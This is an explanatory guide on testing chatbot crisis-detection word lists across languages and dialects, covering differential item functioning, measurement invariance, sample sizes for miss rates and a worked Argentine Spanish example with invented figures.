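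VERA-MH exists only in English. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) caution against translating it automatically, partly because people refer to suicide indirectly in different ways. They also acknowledge that its simulated users mainly reflect the United States. Even in English, the simulated users often didn't follow their instructions on how openly to speak about suicide. Clinicians' ratings of their openness matched those instructions only 37% of the time. A developer who simulates users in Bengali should have Bengali speakers check that users instructed to hint at suicide do so.

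### Comparing errors between languages

With labelled cases in both languages, the developer can compare both misses and false alarms. Comparing only one type of error can make a worse system seem better. On *LinguaSafe*, the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had vulnerability scores of 14 in English, 7 in Arabic and 6 in Thai, where lower is safer. Ning and colleagues found that it was also oversensitive in Arabic and Thai, so part of its apparent safety in those languages may have come from treating harmless text as dangerous.

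The measuring tools also need to be checked in each language. Ning and colleagues relied partly on a keyword filter to decide whether a model had refused a request, but such filters can miss refusals in some languages.

A translated test can have error rates similar to the original's even if its cut-off score is different. In *Fireside Chat on the Asian American, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander*, a researcher describes a review of the Chinese version of the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. Across studies, the questionnaire identified 88% of people with depression and correctly ruled it out in 87% of those without, much like the English version. But the best cut-off score may be different for Chinese speakers. A scored list of crisis words may likewise need a different threshold in each language to do the same job.

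### Cases of equal severity

Miss rates can also differ because the test messages differ. If the Korean messages happen to be vaguer or milder than the English ones, the Korean rule will miss more of them even if it is just as good. Questionnaire researchers handle this problem by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF if people in one group are more likely to say yes to it than people in another group with the same level of depression (Arthurs, Steele and colleagues, 2012, *Are Scores on English and French Versions of the PHQ-9 Comparable?*).

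For a safety rule, the corresponding check is whether cases of equal severity get flagged at different rates in two languages. One way to find out is logistic regression:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*L* + *b*₃*SL*

*P* is the probability that the rule flags a case, and *S* is the clinicians' severity rating for that case. *L* is 0 for English and 1 for the other language. If *b*₂ and *b*₃ are both zero, the rule is equally likely to flag equally severe cases in both languages. If only *b*₂ differs from zero, the rule is stricter or laxer in the new language by the same amount at every severity (uniform DIF). If *b*₃ differs from zero, the gap between the languages changes with severity (non-uniform DIF).

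The table uses invented values to show why the distinction matters. In every column *b*₀ is −3 and *b*₁ is 1.5.

| Severity | English | Uniform DIF (*b*₂ = −1) | Non-uniform DIF (*b*₃ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 82% | 62% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 88% | 73% |

The two faulty translations look the same at severity 2. At severity 4, the one with non-uniform DIF misses 27% of the people in greatest danger, while the other misses 12%, so a developer who tested only moderate cases wouldn't notice the difference.

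One real example is the ninth question of the PHQ-9, which asks about "thoughts that you would be better off dead" or of hurting yourself. Shevlin, Butter and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) and Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, analysed answers from 6,054 people in the UK, Ireland, Spain and Italy. At the same overall level of depression, people in Spain scored lower on this question than people in the UK. The effect was small (−0.155 on a standardized scale), and the researchers reasonably concluded that total scores remain comparable.

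The study can't show why. The Spanish wording may sound stronger, Spaniards may be less willing to admit such thoughts, or they may have fewer of them at a given level of depression. If the last explanation is right, the question is not at fault. For a crisis rule, *S* should therefore measure how much danger the person is in, not how depressed they are.

Researchers often find differential item functioning (DIF) in single questions but little effect on the total score. Arthurs and colleagues compared English and French speakers in Canada and found DIF in three of the PHQ-9's nine questions, though not in the one about suicide. Reich, Rief and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9*, found several affected questions but no noticeable bias in the total. One question may make a group look more depressed and another less, so the differences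 can cancel out in the total. This can't happen when a single phrase triggers a rule. DIF may also be more common between more distant cultures. In *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life*, which covered the UK, Russia, Zimbabwe and India, 30 of 40 questions showed DIF between at least two of the countries.

Reich and colleagues also separated language from culture by comparing Turkish immigrants who answered in Turkish with those who answered in German, and then comparing the second group with Germans who had no migrant background. A chatbot developer in Berlin could make the same comparisons. If the German list misses many messages that people of Turkish background write in German, translating it into Turkish won't fix the problem.

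A whole questionnaire has measurement invariance when it relates to the condition in the same way in every group. Researchers check this in steps: whether the questions group together in the same way (configural invariance), whether each question is tied to the condition equally strongly (metric), and whether equally ill people give the same answers on average (scalar). A word list that assigns points to words, like the Chinese suicide list, has this kind of structure, but a list used only to check for any match does not.

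The same checks work for dialects. *Cultural adaptation to quechua and psychometric analysis of the patient health questionnaire* describes a project in Peru that made separate PHQ-9 versions for three varieties of Quechua and tested them on 970 speakers. The results supported comparing scores across the three varieties.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a rule catches all the crisis messages in a test. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* messages would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. With no misses in 59 crisis messages, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 messages without a miss. As a rough guide, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3 divided by the number of messages.

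If the rule misses one of the 59 messages, the test no longer supports the claim that its miss rate is below 5%. Supporting that claim takes 93 messages with one miss, or 124 with two. A good rule can easily fail the 59-message test, since a rule that misses 2% of crisis messages has only a 30% chance of getting through without a miss. These figures hold only if the messages are a random sample of what people in crisis write, so ten variants of one sentence don't count as ten messages.

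Now suppose a company serves twenty languages with four dialects each.

| Goal for 80 dialects | Crisis messages per dialect | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5%, 95% confidence for each dialect | 59 | 4,720 |
| Miss rate below 5%, 95% confidence that all 80 claims are true | 144 | 11,520 |
| Miss rate below 1%, 95% confidence for each dialect | 299 | 23,920 |

The second row is larger because running eighty tests makes it more likely that some dialect will pass by luck. If every dialect had a miss rate of exactly 5%, about four would still pass the 59-message test. These counts cover only crisis messages. Most messages to a chatbot are ordinary, so a false-alarm rate of 5% is far too high, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes at least another 299 ordinary messages per dialect.

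Crisis messages are hard to collect. If 0.2% of messages express a crisis, someone has to read about 29,500 random messages to find 59, and nearly 2.4 million to find 59 for each of the 80 dialects. Even *LinguaSafe* averages only about 160 entries per language for each of its 23 types of harm. Each dialect needs its own 59 messages because 59 Arabic messages split evenly among four dialects would leave only about 15 for each, and no misses in 15 shows only that the miss rate is below 18%.

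Exposing a bad rule takes far fewer test messages than confirming a good one. If a list misses 40% of crisis messages, the chance that it catches ten in a row is 0.6%. A developer with little money can start with ten or twenty native messages in every dialect, discard the lists that fail badly, and spend the rest of the budget testing the others.

Most word lists will miss far more than 5% of crisis messages, so the practical test is whether the translation misses many more than the original. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%, the test needs about 290 crisis messages in each language.

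### One rule from start to finish

Consider a rule that shows a helpline banner when a message contains a phrase from an English crisis list. A developer wants to use it in Argentina and has a translator produce a Spanish list. A language model also reads every message, so the list doesn't have to catch every message about a crisis. The numbers below are invented.

The developer sets the criteria for success in advance. The share of crisis messages that the Spanish list misses may be at most 10 percentage points higher than the English list's, and the share of ordinary messages it flags at most one point higher. The whole 95% confidence interval for each difference has to stay below its limit. If the list fails for reasons that native speakers can fix, they rewrite it. If the new version also fails, or if clinicians can't agree on which messages call for the banner, the developer drops the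 rule.

Two clinicians in Buenos Aires label the Argentine messages, with a kappa of 0.71. At first they label most messages containing *no doy más* ("I can't take any more") as crises. Two people who have been suicidal point out that Argentines also write this after a long day at work. The four of them then use the rest of each message to decide whether it is a crisis.

| List | Test messages | Crisis messages missed | Ordinary messages flagged |
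|---|---|---|---|
| English | Native English | 120 of 300 (40%) | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) |
| Translated | Translated from English | 126 of 300 (42%) | 18 of 1,500 (1.2%) |
| Translated | Rewritten for Argentina | 144 of 300 (48%) | 24 of 1,500 (1.6%) |
| Translated | Native Argentine | 195 of 300 (65%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Rewritten | New native Argentine | 111 of 300 (37%) | 18 of 1,500 (1.2%) |

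The Spanish list looks almost as good as the English one on translated messages. On native messages, however, its miss rate is 25 percentage points higher (confidence interval 17 to 33), and the share of ordinary messages it flags is 3 points higher. Both differences are clearly over the limits.

The Argentine messages might have been milder, so the developer runs the logistic regression on the crisis messages. The estimate of *b*₂ is −1.0, with an interval from −1.3 to −0.7, so at equal severity the odds that the list catches an Argentine message are a little over a third of the odds for an English one. The list is therefore at fault, and because *b*₃ is close to zero, the gap is about the same at every severity.

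The developer then reads the errors. Ninety of the 195 misses contain phrases that the native speakers recognize at once but that are not on the English list. Of the 60 false alarms, 42 come from people who write *me quiero matar* out of annoyance. People can fix these faults, so the developer decides to rewrite the rule. The native speakers add the missing phrases. *Me quiero matar* now triggers the banner only if the message contains another sign of danger. Otherwise, the chatbot asks whether the user means it.

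The second test needs new messages because the list now contains phrases taken from the old ones. It also has to cover everything again, since a repair can cause errors elsewhere, as Lyu and colleagues found when they reworded their questions. In the second test, the list's miss rate for crisis messages is 3 points lower than the English list's, with an interval from 11 points lower to 5 points higher. For ordinary messages, the interval runs from 0.5 points lower to 0.9 points higher. Both intervals stay within the limits, so the developer keeps the rewritten list for Argentina.

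The company would like to use the Argentine list in Chile too. The list misses 22 of the first 30 Chilean crisis messages, which puts the true miss rate between 54% and 88%. Thirty messages are enough evidence to drop the list there and start again with Chilean phrases.
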